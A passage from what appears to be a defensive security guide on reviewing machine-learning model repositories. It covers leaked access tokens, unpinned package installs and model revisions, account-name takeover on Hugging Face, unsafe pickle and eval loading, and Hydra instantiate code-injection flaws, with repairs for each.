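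Hard-coded tokens appeared in 4,846 apps, about one in 200 of those studied. Of the 3,418 different tokens found, the most common types were RSA private keys, which are used to prove identity or decrypt data (662), keys for Alibaba's cloud service (145) and Hugging Face keys (125). GitHub, OpenAI and Telegram credentials were also common.

| Where the tokens were | Different tokens |
|---|---|
| Source code on Hugging Face | 2,934 |
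| Source code on ModelScope | 197 |
| Container images on Hugging Face | 357 |
| Container images on Replicate | 393 |

These four numbers add up to more than 3,418, so some tokens must have been in more than one place. An official Replicate app had a Hugging Face token belonging to the Replicate team's own account in its container image. Gu and colleagues found the same token in the images of 76 other apps, and they explain that developers often build on base images that already contain tokens. A developer could therefore have published Replicate's token even after reviewing all of their own code.

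Because Hugging Face already scans for secrets, the researchers conclude that many hard-coded tokens "remain undetected", but their numbers do not quite establish this. Hugging Face notifies authors about verified secrets and normally leaves the file in place, so a token may remain because its owner ignored the email or because the token no longer works. Ayrey thinks that owners who receive a warning and never revoke the key are a large part of the problem. Some of the 3,418 may also be false alarms, about 300 if KeySentinel was as precise here as in its own benchmark.

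The rate of one in 200 should not be applied to model repositories. Apps often need keys for paid services they call while running, whereas most model repositories contain no Python. The ways tokens spread are more likely to apply to models, since a model author can also copy a colleague's file or publish a container image.

Ayrey's team, at the company that makes TruffleHog, searched Hugging Face's public datasets and found 221,303 different working credentials in 6,003 of them. Most came from web pages and code collected for training. Of the Hugging Face tokens whose origin the team could trace, about 700 had arrived this way, and the owners had leaked 63 themselves. One key for a blockchain service, which a user had pasted into a ChatGPT conversation, was in 1,131 datasets.

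No comparable scan of model repositories appears to have been published. Lasso Security's 2023 search for exposed Hugging Face tokens is now mainly of historical interest and did not measure how many model repositories contain one. GitGuardian's count of leaks in 2025 is more recent but covers GitHub. GitGuardian found Hugging Face keys there more than 130,000 times, counting repeat appearances of the same key.

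### Repairing fault A

The owner should revoke the token before touching the file. Revoking it disables every copy at once, including those in caches, forks and images that the owner doesn't know about. Creating a new token is not enough if the old one stays active. For organisations on its Enterprise plan, Hugging Face automatically revokes its own tokens when they appear in a public repository, according to Ayrey, but other users have to revoke theirs themselves. Once the token is revoked, Hugging Face suggests running TruffleHog again to check that the token now shows as unverified.

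A reviewer who finds someone else's token should report it privately, because a public comment would lead other people to it. When Gu and colleagues could not find an email address for a developer, they asked for one on the app's discussion page and then sent the details by email.

Next, the owner checks the storage service's access logs for use by strangers, starting from the first upload that contained the token, which may be months before anyone noticed it. For a Hugging Face write token, the owner also needs to check recent commits in every repository the token could change, since changes made by someone who found the token would appear under the owner's name.

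The code may not need a replacement. Nothing in the listing uses `STORAGE_TOKEN`, so its author can simply delete the line. Where the code does need access to a private file, each user should supply their own credential. The Python code checker Ruff has a version of Bandit's B107 rule, and its documentation page, Astral's *hardcoded-password-default (S107)*, recommends keeping secrets in environment variables or in files that stay out of version control. An environment variable is a named value that the user sets outside the program:

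```python
import os

def storage_token():
    token = os.environ.get("HERON_STORAGE_TOKEN")
    if token is None:
        raise RuntimeError("Set HERON_STORAGE_TOKEN to use private files.")
    return token
```

If the author sends the same token to every user, it is still a shared secret, even outside the file. The new token should also grant as few permissions as possible. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) recommends separate identities for reading and writing. Hugging Face offers fine-grained tokens, which the owner can limit to particular repositories and actions. BeyondMachines reported that Hugging Face urged users to switch to these in 2024, after an intruder gained access to secrets that developers had stored for their Spaces. Even a properly stored credential may therefore need replacing, which is much easier if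 it is not in the code.

Code that reads a credential from the environment can still leak it by printing it. Gu and colleagues flagged 936 hosted apps whose code appeared to write such secrets to a log. They checked 500 of these apps by hand and confirmed that 94 did. At the time of the study, any Hugging Face user could read the logs of any public app. In a model repository, the reviewer should search for `print` and logging calls that include the token or a whole settings object.

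Cleaning the history comes after all this. Git tools can remove the token from old commits, and the author then has to force-push the new history to the hub. Every rewritten commit and every commit after it gets a new hash, so old versions that users have pinned may no longer load. Since a revoked token is harmless, some authors will reasonably leave the history alone. Rewriting is more worthwhile if the old files also contain something that nobody can revoke, such as personal data. An author who has published a container image should rebuild it from a clean base.

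The last step is to scan before every push, because Hugging Face's own scan runs only after the files have reached the hub. *Credential Scanning*, from the software project QDash, describes a setup that an author could copy. Betterleaks, a pattern-based scanner, checks the changed files on the developer's machine and blocks the commit if it finds a match. After each push, TruffleHog searches the Git history and reports only secrets that still work. A stricter check makes sense before the commit because a false alarm then wastes only a few seconds, while a missed token may be public minutes later.

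The local scan should include archives and other large files. At launch, Truffle Security's Hugging Face scanner could search models, datasets, Spaces and discussions, but not files in Git LFS, which stores large files separately. Ayrey's team did search LFS files in its later dataset scan. An archive like `backup.tar` could end up in Git LFS, so it is safer to unpack it and scan the contents before uploading, or to leave it out of the repository.

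## Pinning what the code downloads and installs

Recording a commit hash fixes the contents of one repository, but its code can still download other code that the hash does not cover. In the invented repository, fault B installs the package `heron-kernels` and fault C loads a second model, `heron-encoder`, without a pin. The code each line downloads depends on what other people have published by the time the line runs.

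| How outside code arrives | Who can change it after the review |
|---|---|
| The model's code installs a package during import (B) | The maintainers of the package and of everything it depends on |
| A requirements file accepts a range of versions | The same people, with any new release inside the range |
| The model's code loads a second model repository (C) | Anyone who can write to that repository |
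| An `auto_map` entry names another repository | Anyone who can write to the repository with the code |
| The library downloads a compiled kernel from a hub | Anyone who can write to the kernel's repository |

Each row also includes anyone who takes over one of these people's accounts or finds their access token.

A kernel here is a small compiled program that performs one operation, such as attention, quickly on a graphics card. It is downloaded as machine code, so a reviewer cannot read it like a Python file. Pinning a kernel's repository keeps out later changes but does not show what the pinned file does. GitLab's *Advisory Database* lists a flaw in versions of Transformers before 5.3.0 that allowed downloaded kernels to run without the user's permission.

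### Packages installed during import

The command in fault B doesn't specify a version, so pip, Python's standard installer, normally fetches the newest release compatible with the user's machine. Two people who load the same commit a week apart may run different code. Once the package is installed, the `try` succeeds, and the user keeps that version until something upgrades it. The package's code can run before the import, because pip executes the build script if it receives source code instead of a ready-built file.

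The author may never have seen this command run, since the package was probably already on their machine. If they built `heron_kernels` locally and never published it, the name `heron-kernels` may still be free on PyPI, and whoever registers it first would control what the command installs for every later user.

The name in an import statement can also differ from the package name pip needs. For example, `cv2` comes from the package `opencv-python`. When a package is missing, Transformers suggests an installation command built from the import names, so users should look up the right package before running the command.

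YOLOv5, a family of object-detection models from Ultralytics, shows why a careful developer might install packages automatically. In an August 2025 copy of its *hubconf.py*, importing the file installs nothing, but requesting a model such as `yolov5s` calls the helper `_create`, which passes the project's `requirements.txt` to `check_requirements` before loading the weights. A reviewer who searched `_create` for `pip` would find no match, because the installation happens in another file.

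In the current source code of the company's main package, `ultralytics`, a function with the same name compares each listed package with the installed version. If a package is missing or too old, the function logs a message and starts the installation without asking the user. It uses the installer uv if the user has it and pip otherwise, and the commands contain no hashes. With uv, it adds an option that permits changes to a Python installation managed by the operating system. Another option takes the best version from any package index the user has set up, so a public package could displace a private one of the same name.

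Users can turn this off by setting the environment variable `YOLO_AUTOINSTALL` to false, which makes Ultralytics' function only log a warning about what is missing. Version 8.3.243 added a second variable, `ULTRALYTICS_SKIP_REQUIREMENTS_CHECKS`, which skips the whole check. Ultralytics' *New Release* recommends it for locked environments. Both variables help only users who know about them before loading a model. A reviewer should also confirm that the model's code calls Ultralytics' function, since another function with the same name might ignore both variables.

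### Version ranges

In a copy from May 2024, Ultralytics' *YOLOv5 requirements* list 18 packages. Seventeen have a minimum version, `psutil` has no version constraint, and none has a maximum. The line `ultralytics>=8.0.232` accepts every later release of the company's own package. The requirements check changes nothing on a machine that already meets the minimums, but on a new machine pip chooses from the releases available that day, including any published after the model was reviewed.

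Writing `==` instead of `>=` fixes the version number but not necessarily the exact file. One release can contain several files for different systems, and its owner may be able to add another later. A second package index may also offer a different file under the same name and version number. Specifying a hash as well identifies the exact file, because a hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents, and even a small change to them produces a different one.

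### Names that change hands

The owner of `heron-encoder` could also lose control of its name. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of Unit 42, the threat research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describe how this happens on Hugging Face. When a user or organisation deletes its account, the account name becomes available again. Somebody else can register it, create a repository with the old model's name, and receive every request from code that still refers to the old model.

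If an owner deletes an account, its models disappear, and programs that load them fail until someone takes the name. A takeover is harder to notice if the owner transferred the models first. Suppose `example-lab` gives its models to another organisation and then deletes its own account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so existing code keeps working and nobody has a reason to update it. If a stranger then registers `example-lab` and uploads a model called `heron-encoder`, the redirect stops and the same code loads the stranger's model.

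Saraf and Balassiano tested this on two cloud services that offer models from Hugging Face. In Google's Vertex AI, they found models that Google had marked as deployable although the accounts that published them no longer existed. They registered one of the account names, uploaded a model with code that connected back to them, and deployed it, which gave them access to the container running the model. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They also found thousands of open-source projects on GitHub that referred to models under account names that were available to register, sometimes in default arguments and documentation. These projects were exposed to the attack, but the only takeovers Saraf and Balassiano describe are their own tests.

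After Saraf and Balassiano reported the risk to Google in February 2025, the company began a daily scan that blocks Vertex AI users from deploying models whose authors' accounts no longer exist. The scan might miss a name that somebody registers again within a day. Hugging Face does not appear to have announced a comparable change, and Saraf and Balassiano wrote in September 2025 that the risk remained. A name should not become available just because its account is inactive. Hugging Face neither removes inactive accounts nor transfers their names, according to a reply on its behalf in the forum thread *Claiming inactive username*. GitHub, which hosts the repositories behind PyTorch Hub, also refuses requests to release names that look unused.

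For fault C, a reviewer can check that the `example-lab` account still exists and that its model page does not redirect to another owner. If it redirects, the author should put the new name in the code. The check covers only the day the reviewer makes it, so the author should also pin the call.

### Branches, tags and commits

The `revision` setting in Transformers accepts a branch name, a tag or a commit hash, according to Hugging Face's documentation. A branch such as `main` moves to the newest commit with every upload. A tag such as `v1.0.0` normally stays on one commit, but someone with write access can delete it and recreate it on another. Git calculates a commit hash from the files and their history, so a commit with different files has a different hash.

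Only a commit hash therefore pins a download. Bandit's *B615*, the rule for unsafe downloads from Hugging Face, likewise lists `revision="main"` and `revision="v1.0.0"` as unsafe. It would also report fault C, which has no revision. The rule flagged 3,803 calls in the Hugging Face repositories that Siddiq and colleagues scanned, and it was the most common medium-severity finding on Hugging Face, OpenCSG and ModelScope.

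A pin also helps when someone else takes over a repository's name. The new repository won't contain the pinned commit, so the download will fail unless the new owner has copied in the original history. In that case, the pinned hash retrieves the same files the reviewer read.

### `revision` and `code_revision`

A user can pin a model correctly and still receive new code, because `revision` applies to the repository named in the loading call. If `auto_map` refers to a different repository, Transformers takes the code's version from a separate setting, `code_revision`. The library's source code shows that if the user doesn't set `code_revision`, Transformers uses `revision` for code in the same repository and the default branch for code in any other. A user who pinned the fine-tuned Phi-3 model described earlier would therefore get fixed weights from that model's repository but the latest Python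 code from Microsoft's.

| Where the Python code is | Effect of pinning `revision` | Effect of also pinning `code_revision` |
|---|---|---|
| In the model's own repository | Fixes the weights and the code | None needed |
| In another repository named in `auto_map` | Fixes the weights only | Fixes the code too |
| In a repository that the model's code loads itself (C) | Fixes neither for that repository | None, because the pin belongs in the model's code |

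A call accepts only one `code_revision`. If the configuration class and the model class come from different repositories, no single hash exists in both, so the simplest solution is to copy the code into one place. Within one repository, a user who wants the new weights but has reviewed only the old code can set `revision` to the new commit and `code_revision` to the old one, provided the old code still works with the new weights.

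### When Transformers looks up the version twice

An unpinned load can mix files from two versions of a single repository. To prevent this, Transformers stores the commit hash it gets with the configuration and reuses it for later downloads. A developer who asked about the stored hash in the forum thread *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained* read the code the same way.

Zaban and Shani (2026), researchers at the security company Zafran, found a gap in the mechanism. Their post, *FaceHugger*, mostly concerns flaws in Diffusers that have since been fixed, but it also reports that some loading paths in Transformers do not pass the stored hash to the function that fetches the Python files. That function looks up the branch again, and if someone has uploaded a new commit in the meantime, it downloads and runs the newer code. By then the user has already given permission.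 Transformers logs only its usual warning about unpinned downloads, so users have little reason to suspect a change.

The time between the two lookups is short; Zaban and Shani measured about 0.3 seconds for a similar gap in Diffusers. An attacker could hardly hit one chosen user, but someone with write access to a popular repository could repeatedly upload harmful code and remove it at once until some downloads fell into the gap. Leaving the code there would reach far more users. The gap mainly makes the attack harder to discover, because anyone who inspects the repository afterwards sees clean files.

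Zaban and Shani say that Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged the problem. Their post of July 27, 2026 names no version of Transformers that fixes it, and Hugging Face does not appear to have announced one since, so it is safest to assume that the gap is still open. Setting `revision` to a full commit hash avoids the problem for code in the same repository, because both lookups then lead to the same commit, but setting `revision="main"` does not. Code in another repository also needs `code_revision`.

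### Repairing faults B and C

For fault B, the author removes the installation command and lets the import fail with a useful message:

```python
# ---- kernels_heron.py ----
try:
    from heron_kernels import attention
except ImportError as error:
    raise ImportError(
        "Install the packages in requirements.txt before loading Heron."
    ) from error
```

The requirements file then gives an exact version and a hash for each package. The version number here is invented, and the real hash would replace the words in angle brackets:

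```text
heron-kernels==1.4.2 \
    --hash=sha256:<64 hexadecimal digits>
```

Users install the listed packages themselves with `pip install --require-hashes -r requirements.txt`. With that option, pip rejects any file whose hash is not on the list. It also requires a hash for every package that the listed packages depend on. The list can therefore be long, and most authors will want to generate it with a tool such as `pip-compile`. A package with separate files for Windows, Linux and macOS needs a hash for each file. Users now see the installation as a separate step and can run it in a fresh environment or decide against it.

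Fault C needs one more argument:

```python
model.encoder = AutoModel.from_pretrained(
    "example-lab/heron-encoder",
    revision="<full commit hash>",     # C repaired
    trust_remote_code=True,            # E remains
)
```

Before choosing the hash, the author has to review the encoder's code at that commit and anything that code downloads. If the encoder's `auto_map` refers to a third repository, the call that loads the encoder also needs `code_revision`. Users who load the main model should pin it in their own call, or its owner could remove the encoder's pin in the next upload.

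A reviewer cannot edit someone else's repository and may not want to wait for its author to change it. Saraf and Balassiano recommend that organisations with sensitive systems scan a model, copy it to storage they control and load it from there. The copy keeps working if the author deletes the original or rewrites its history. Hugging Face's `snapshot_download` function is suitable for making the copy. According to a forum reply reposted on longform.social, it finds one exact commit and uses that for the whole download. PyTorch Hub can load a model from a local folder with `source="local"`.

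A copied folder can still point to files on the internet. The reviewer should search its `auto_map` entries for the two hyphens that mark another repository, copy the Python files those entries name into the folder, and shorten the entries to local file names. For the invented model, the reviewer also has to add `heron-encoder` to the copy and change the call in `modeling_heron.py` to use its local path. Setting the environment variable `HF_HUB_OFFLINE` to `1` then makes any overlooked download through Hugging Face's library fail. This setting does not stop pip, so fault B still needs a separate fix.

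The copy also needs protection. Siddiq and colleagues describe an attacker who changes files in a mirror or local cache while the original repository stays clean. In the mode described above, pip recalculates a package's hash before installing it, but Transformers does not normally check cached Python files against the commit hash before running them. It uses that hash mainly to request the right files. On a shared server, the folder that holds the copy should therefore be read-only for the accounts that load models.

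### Keeping pins up to date

Pinning a dependency to an exact version blocks fixes as well as unwanted changes. The YOLOv5 requirements file sets minimum versions of `setuptools` and `wheel` to avoid known vulnerabilities, according to its comments. The comment on `wheel` calls it "pinned", but `wheel>=0.38.0` is a minimum and allows later fixes. If the file had pinned an older, vulnerable version exactly, every user would have stayed on it. Likewise, anyone who has pinned the loading library, Transformers, to a version before 5.3.0 still has the kernel flaw.

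Users can limit this drawback by reviewing their pins on fixed dates, perhaps once a month, and whenever an advisory affects a pinned item. Packages pinned to exact versions are easy to review, because a tool such as `pip-audit` can compare them with published advisories. Model repositories need more attention. An author who fixes a mistake in a modelling file often mentions it only in the commit history, if at all, so a user who waits for an advisory may never hear of the fix.

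The reviewer reads what has changed between the pinned commit and the newest one in the Python and configuration files, especially `auto_map` and any new downloads or installations. This usually takes much less time than the first review. If the changes are acceptable, the reviewer tests the new version and replaces the old hash. Routine package updates can wait a few days after release, which gives other people time to notice a hijacked package, but a fix for a flaw that affects the model should be installed as soon as someone has checked it.

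## Keeping configuration data from being run as code

Pinning every download would not fix faults D and F in the invented repository. In fault D, the code runs `eval` on a field in `config.json`, and in fault F, it opens the pickle file `vocab.pkl` without restrictions. An attacker could exploit either fault by editing a data file, without changing the Python files.

### Why authors let data choose code

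The scaling factor in fault D is one divided by the square root of 64, or 0.125. Writing it as `64 ** -0.5` shows where the number comes from and lets someone who trains a wider model change the formula without touching the code. Pickle is also convenient because it saves almost any Python object in one line, including some that JSON cannot store, such as a dictionary whose keys are pairs of text fragments. Researchers also use it to save a pipeline, meaning a model and the steps that prepare its input.

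| What the loading code does | Why authors do it | What someone who edits the data can choose |
|---|---|---|
| Runs `eval` on a setting | Settings can be formulas | Any Python expression |
| Inserts a setting into a shell command | Existing command-line tools do the work | Extra commands |
| Opens a pickle file without restrictions | One line restores a whole object | Functions for Python to call while it rebuilds the object |
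| Passes settings to a general object builder | Changing a name swaps one part of the model for another | Any function that Python can import, and its arguments |

A shell, the program that interprets typed commands, treats certain punctuation marks as separators between commands. If loading code inserts a folder name from the configuration into a shell command, whoever sets the folder name can add a command of their own. Authors can avoid this by giving `subprocess.run` a list of arguments, which go to the program without passing through a shell. They should still hard-code the program's name and reject values that begin with a hyphen, because many programs read those as options.

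Anyone who can upload a new `config.json` can usually upload a new `modeling_heron.py` as well, so fault D matters mainly when the two files come from different people. For example, someone might publish a fine-tuned copy of the model whose `auto_map` points to the original code. A careful user can read that code and pin it with `code_revision`, but the settings still come from the copy's owner, who can choose what `eval` runs.

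### Replacing a pickle file

Transformers4Rec, an NVIDIA library for building recommendation systems, had the same weakness as fault F (Girnus, 2025, *CVE-2025-23298*). Its function for resuming training from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's state) called PyTorch's `torch.load` without any restriction, so code hidden in a checkpoint would have run before any weights loaded. NVIDIA fixed this by letting the function rebuild only objects of approved classes.

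Recent versions of `torch.load` accept only weights by default, unlike the PyTorch Hub helper described earlier. That default doesn't protect against fault F, which calls `pickle.load` directly. Developers still find such calls in current software. *CVE-2026-24228* (2026), an entry in the database of INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, covers unsafe deserialisation in versions of NVIDIA's NeMo framework before 2.7.3. In July 2026 the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys and reports vulnerabilities, published an advisory about NeMo's checkpoint loading, which may concern the same flaw.

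The vocabulary in the invented repository needs no pickle, because it only matches pieces of text with numbers. The author can convert it to JSON once and change the tokeniser to read the new file:

```python
# ---- convert_vocab.py: the author runs this once, on their own file ----
import json, pickle

with open("vocab.pkl", "rb") as f:
    vocab = pickle.load(f)
with open("vocab.json", "w", encoding="utf-8") as f:
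    json.dump(vocab, f, ensure_ascii=False)

# ---- tokenization_heron.py ----
import json
from transformers import PreTrainedTokenizer

class HeronTokenizer(PreTrainedTokenizer):
    vocab_files_names = {"vocab_file": "vocab.json"}

    def __init__(self, vocab_file, **kwargs):
        with open(vocab_file, encoding="utf-8") as f:
            self.vocab = json.load(f)                  # F repaired
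        super().__init__(**kwargs)
```

JSON turns every dictionary key into text, so a table that maps numbers to words would come back with text keys instead of numbers. The tokeniser can rebuild that table from the one that maps words to numbers. A reviewer should convert somebody else's pickle file in a sandbox, since the conversion script has to open the file. If an author needs pickle, a loader that accepts only types on an allow-list, like the one in NVIDIA's *core.safe_globals*, is much safer than the ordinary loader.

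### How Hydra builds objects from text

General object builders are harder to recognise than `eval`, because the code that calls them looks like routine set-up. The best-known one in machine learning is a function called `instantiate()` in Hydra, a configuration library that Meta maintains. It reads settings like these, which are invented:

```yaml
encoder:
  _target_: heron.layers.WideEncoder
  width: 512
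```

Hydra imports `heron.layers` and calls its `WideEncoder` with a width of 512. A researcher can try another encoder by changing one line of text. Settings can contain further `_target_` entries, and Hydra builds those objects too, so a single call can assemble a complete model.

Despite its name, the function can call ordinary functions as well as create objects from classes, according to Hydra's documentation, which also lists a second name for it, `call`. It can call Python's built-in functions, including those that run text as code. Someone who controls both the target and its arguments can therefore run any program with the user's permissions.

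### NeMo, Uni2TS and FlexTok

In January 2026 Unit 42 reported that three libraries had passed settings from downloaded models to `instantiate()` without checking them: NVIDIA's NeMo, a framework for building AI models; Salesforce's Uni2TS, which runs models that forecast time series; and FlexTok, from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL, which encodes and decodes images. The developers of each library apparently expected the settings to name only that library's classes.

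| Library | Where the settings were | Repair | CVE number |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo | `model_config.yaml`, inside the model archive | Version 2.3.2 | CVE-2025-23304, published August 13, 2025 |
| Uni2TS | `config.json` | July 31, 2025 | CVE-2026-22584, published January 9, 2026 |
| FlexTok | `config.json` or the metadata of the weight file | June 2025 | None reported |

A CVE number identifies one vulnerability in a product. Palo Alto Networks, Unit 42's parent company, told all three groups about the vulnerabilities in April 2025, so they fixed them months before the findings were published.

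A NeMo model is an archive that contains a weight file and a YAML settings file. When a user loads one, NeMo reads the YAML file and passes it to Hydra before the model class begins to initialise. The same happens if the user names a Hugging Face model instead of a local file. Unit 42 thinks the flaw had existed since at least 2020. PyTorch's allow-list should have stopped harmful code in the pickled weights, but it did not apply to the YAML file.

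Uni2TS reads weights only from safetensors files. It loads its models through a class in Hugging Face's `huggingface_hub` library that passes values from `config.json` to the model. That class has a little-used feature for converting particular values first. Salesforce's developers used it to convert one setting with Hydra's `instantiate()`, so whoever wrote `config.json` could choose a function for Hydra to call.

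FlexTok also uses only safetensors, and the harmful settings could have been inside the weight file itself. The format's metadata consists of pairs of text strings, but FlexTok's settings include lists. Its developers therefore stored the lists as text in Python notation and decoded them with `ast.literal_eval`, a standard function that accepts only plain values such as numbers, strings and lists. This function cannot run arbitrary code, although a hostile input can exhaust memory or crash the program. FlexTok then passed the decoded settings to Hydra, which could run arbitrary code. The safetensors format worked as designed in both libraries, but it does not restrict how they use the text afterwards.

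The vulnerable code was in libraries that users had installed themselves. A harmful model repository would not have needed any Python files, and the trust flag in Transformers would not have applied. A reviewer who listed only the repository's own code would have found nothing.

The two CVE entries score nearly identical flaws very differently. NVIDIA rated NeMo's flaw 7.8 out of 10, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-23304* (2025), while GitLab's *CVE-2026-22584* (2026) and INCIBE's entry of the same name put Uni2TS's at 9.8. NVIDIA's score is for an attacker who already has some access to the machine, whereas the Uni2TS score is for one who attacks over a network without an account. Both flaws are scored as needing no action from the user, although somebody has to load the model. NVIDIA filed its flaw under path traversal (CWE-22), an unrelated weakness in handling file locations, so a search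 for code injection by CWE number would miss it.

In January 2026, more than 700 models on Hugging Face were in NeMo's format, including NVIDIA's popular Parakeet speech models. Salesforce's models had hundreds of thousands of downloads, and FlexTok's had tens of thousands. In October 2025, Unit 42 counted over a hundred Python libraries used by models on Hugging Face, nearly 50 of which used Hydra in some way. Those libraries are not necessarily vulnerable. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Hydra-Core package* (2026) explains that an attack requires a program to pass untrusted settings or model metadata to `instantiate()`, and many programs use Hydra only for settings that their own users write.

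As of December 2025, Unit 42 had found no model that exploited these flaws. Its parent company sells a scanner that can recognise such models, so this finding carries some weight, but attackers may have sent files directly to chosen victims instead of posting them on a public hub.

### Why a block-list of names fails

After the three flaws were found, Hydra's developers wrote a block-list to forbid dangerous functions by name. The version Unit 42 examined compared each target with the list before importing anything, and rejected exact matches.

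A Python function can be reached by more than one name, because a module that imports another module keeps a reference to it. If `heron.layers` imports Python's `math` module, a configuration can reach the square root function as `math.sqrt` or as `heron.layers.math.sqrt`. Dangerous functions also have alternative names, both in the standard library and in the application's own modules. A block-list would need to include all of them, and the next release of any installed package could add more.

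An allow-list of name prefixes has a related problem. A rule that accepts everything beginning with `heron.` would also accept the route to `math` through `heron.layers`. NVIDIA's repair for NeMo therefore checks both the name and the object it leads to. The new function, `safe_instantiate`, works in this order:

1. It searches the whole configuration for `_target_` entries, including nested ones, because Hydra would build those as well.
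2. It compares the start of each name with an allow-list of packages, such as NeMo and PyTorch.
3. It imports the target and looks at the object itself, checking whether it is a subclass of an expected class and whether the module it really comes from is on an allow-list.

A function from the operating system module fails the last check even if its name begins with `nemo`, because Python records where the function came from. The check on names is still useful because importing a module runs its top-level code. A loader that resolved every name first and checked afterwards could run unwanted code before rejecting the target.

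Salesforce's fix accepts only modules on an explicit list. FlexTok's developers chose a list of individual classes, which is less risky than a list of packages. They also switched to YAML for their settings, and they now warn users that FlexTok executes strings in model files as code and to load only models they trust. YAML can also be unsafe because some of Python's YAML loaders can rebuild arbitrary objects, much as pickle does, while `yaml.safe_load` returns only plain data.

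Allowing a whole package can permit too much, even when the names are genuine. NVIDIA's *bridge.utils.instantiate_utils*, part of a related library, combines an allow-list of prefixes with a block-list. Each allowed prefix ends in a dot, so allowing `heron.` does not also allow a package called `heron_tools`. The block-list covers parts of Transformers, including the module that downloads and imports custom code. Without that block, a configuration might use an approved library to fetch and run a stranger's Python file.

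Another library in the NeMo family has no such limits. NVIDIA describes the library's handling of targets as intentionally permissive and tells users to treat it as code execution. This is reasonable for settings that researchers write for their own experiments, but it would be dangerous for a settings file that came with a stranger's model.

### Hydra's own safeguards

Hydra has since released the block-list. Red Hat's *Bug 2521165 (CVE-2026-68508)* (2026), from August, lists all versions of Hydra before 1.3.4 as vulnerable and the problem as fixed in 1.3.4, which blocks some targets by default. Hydra's documentation warns that the list is not a complete security boundary. The released list may catch more names than the draft Unit 42 examined, but a tool that checks installed packages against published advisories will pass version 1.3.4 even though a program that passes untrusted settings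 to it may still be open to attack.

Many users lack even this protection. The pepy.tech download statistics page *hydra-core* shows that version 1.3.2, which does not have the block-list, accounted for 27.7% of Hydra's downloads in the latest quarter. Two other old releases without it bring the total to at least 30%. The count includes automated tests, so the share of users affected may differ.

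A stronger safeguard is on its way. In Hydra 1.4, the program that calls `instantiate()` can supply an allow-list, which the developers call an execution whitelist:

```python
encoder = instantiate(
    cfg.encoder,
    _execution_whitelist_="heron.layers.WideEncoder",
)
```

Hydra's developers added the checks because settings sometimes come with downloaded models and checkpoints, according to *Instantiate target whitelist*. Version 1.4 was still a release candidate in late October 2026, and the newest stable version listed on pepy.tech is 1.3.8. Without an allow-list, version 1.4 only issues a warning and falls back on the block-list. Version 1.5 will require either an allow-list or an explicit instruction to turn off the checks.

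Hydra's *Execution whitelist* requires the list to come from trusted Python code, because an attacker could add an entry if the program read the list from the same configuration as the targets. An entry can cover one function or a whole package, but each function from Python's standard library needs its own entry. Hydra's *Restricted targets* describes functions that no entry can permit. One is `getattr`, which looks up part of an object by name, because a configuration could use it to choose a second function that isn't on the list.

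Hydra checks which function the configuration selects, but does not limit what that function does. If an author allows a function that opens pickle files, the configuration can choose which file it opens. Hydra warns that the lower-level functions `get_class` and `get_method` bypass the allow-list, so a reviewer should search for them as well as for `instantiate`.

Other libraries have their own builders. The one in LiBai, a toolkit for training large models, reads the same `_target_` key, so that key is worth searching for too. A reviewer can unpack the YAML file from a NeMo archive and read it as text. The safetensors library can print a safetensors file's metadata without loading the model. A `_target_` entry is normal in these files. Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats* lists suspicious code in the target as a further condition for flagging a model, and a reviewer can also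 look for targets outside the model's own library.

### Repairing fault D with a fixed table

An author who controls the code can usually do without an object builder. Instead, the code can contain a fixed table and let data only select an entry from it, never specify the code to run. NeMoS, a library of statistical models for neuroscience (unrelated to NVIDIA's NeMo), does this when it loads a saved model. The saved file contains text such as `nemos.glm.glm.GLM`, which looks like a Hydra target, but NeMoS uses it only as a key in a table of five model classes.

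For fault D, the simplest repair is to store the number `0.125` in `config.json` and delete the call to `eval`. If users need a choice of formulas, the author can write them in the code and let the configuration pick one:

```python
# Before
self.scale = eval(config.attention_scale)              # D

# After: near the top of modeling_heron.py
SCALES = {
    "inverse_sqrt": lambda config: config.head_width ** -0.5,
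    "none": lambda config: 1.0,
    "64 ** -0.5": lambda config: 0.125,    # text in older copies
}

# After: in HeronModel.__init__
choice = config.attention_scale
if choice not in SCALES:
    raise ValueError(f"Unknown attention_scale: {choice!r}")
self.scale = SCALES[choice](config)                    # D repaired
```

The new configuration sets `attention_scale` to `"inverse_sqrt"` and `head_width` to `64`. The third entry supports fine-tuned copies that still have the old setting. Its key looks like a formula, but Python only compares it with the text in the configuration and never evaluates it.

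Some common shortcuts look similar but are less safe. Limiting the names available to `eval` is unreliable, because an expression can often reach other objects through the attributes of ordinary values. Using `getattr` to find a configured name in a module such as `torch.nn` exposes everything in that module, including whatever it has imported. `ast.literal_eval` would stop the code from running, but it would also reject `64 ** -0.5`, which is a calculation rather than a plain value.

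A table limits which code runs, but the author still has to check the numbers in the configuration. A `head_width` of zero would stop the model from loading, and a very large value could use up the machine's memory if the model creates layers of that size. Before the model is built, `HeronConfig` can reject anything that is not a whole number within a sensible range.

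## Checking that the permission setting holds

In fault E of the invented repository, `HeronModel` loads a second model, `heron-encoder`, with the trust flag fixed to `True`. The author probably added the argument because the encoder has custom code and would not load without it. Users must turn the flag on themselves to load `HeronModel`, which is also custom code, but they may have read only the main repository before agreeing. Fault E extends their permission to another repository, and they see no prompt or error message about it.

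The same line is more dangerous in a library that people install to load models, because it can run a stranger's code even when the user has turned the flag off. Several widely used libraries have had this flaw or a related one, so a reviewer who relies on the flag should first check that it works in the installed versions.

### What the flag promises

Transformers should not run any Python from a model repository when the flag is off. Turning it on permits every custom file that the loading call reaches, including files that `auto_map` references in other repositories. A user therefore cannot approve the modelling file but refuse the configuration file.

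Granting permission also does not isolate the code. Siddiq and colleagues reviewed the safeguards on the five hubs they studied as of October 2025 and found that none fully sandboxes custom code while a model loads. A verified badge on Hugging Face confirms which organisation owns an account, but not that anyone has audited its code. ModelScope warns about custom code only after downloading it. OpenMMLab's maintainers review each contribution before accepting it, which is practical for a hub with 16 repositories.

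### What developers think it does

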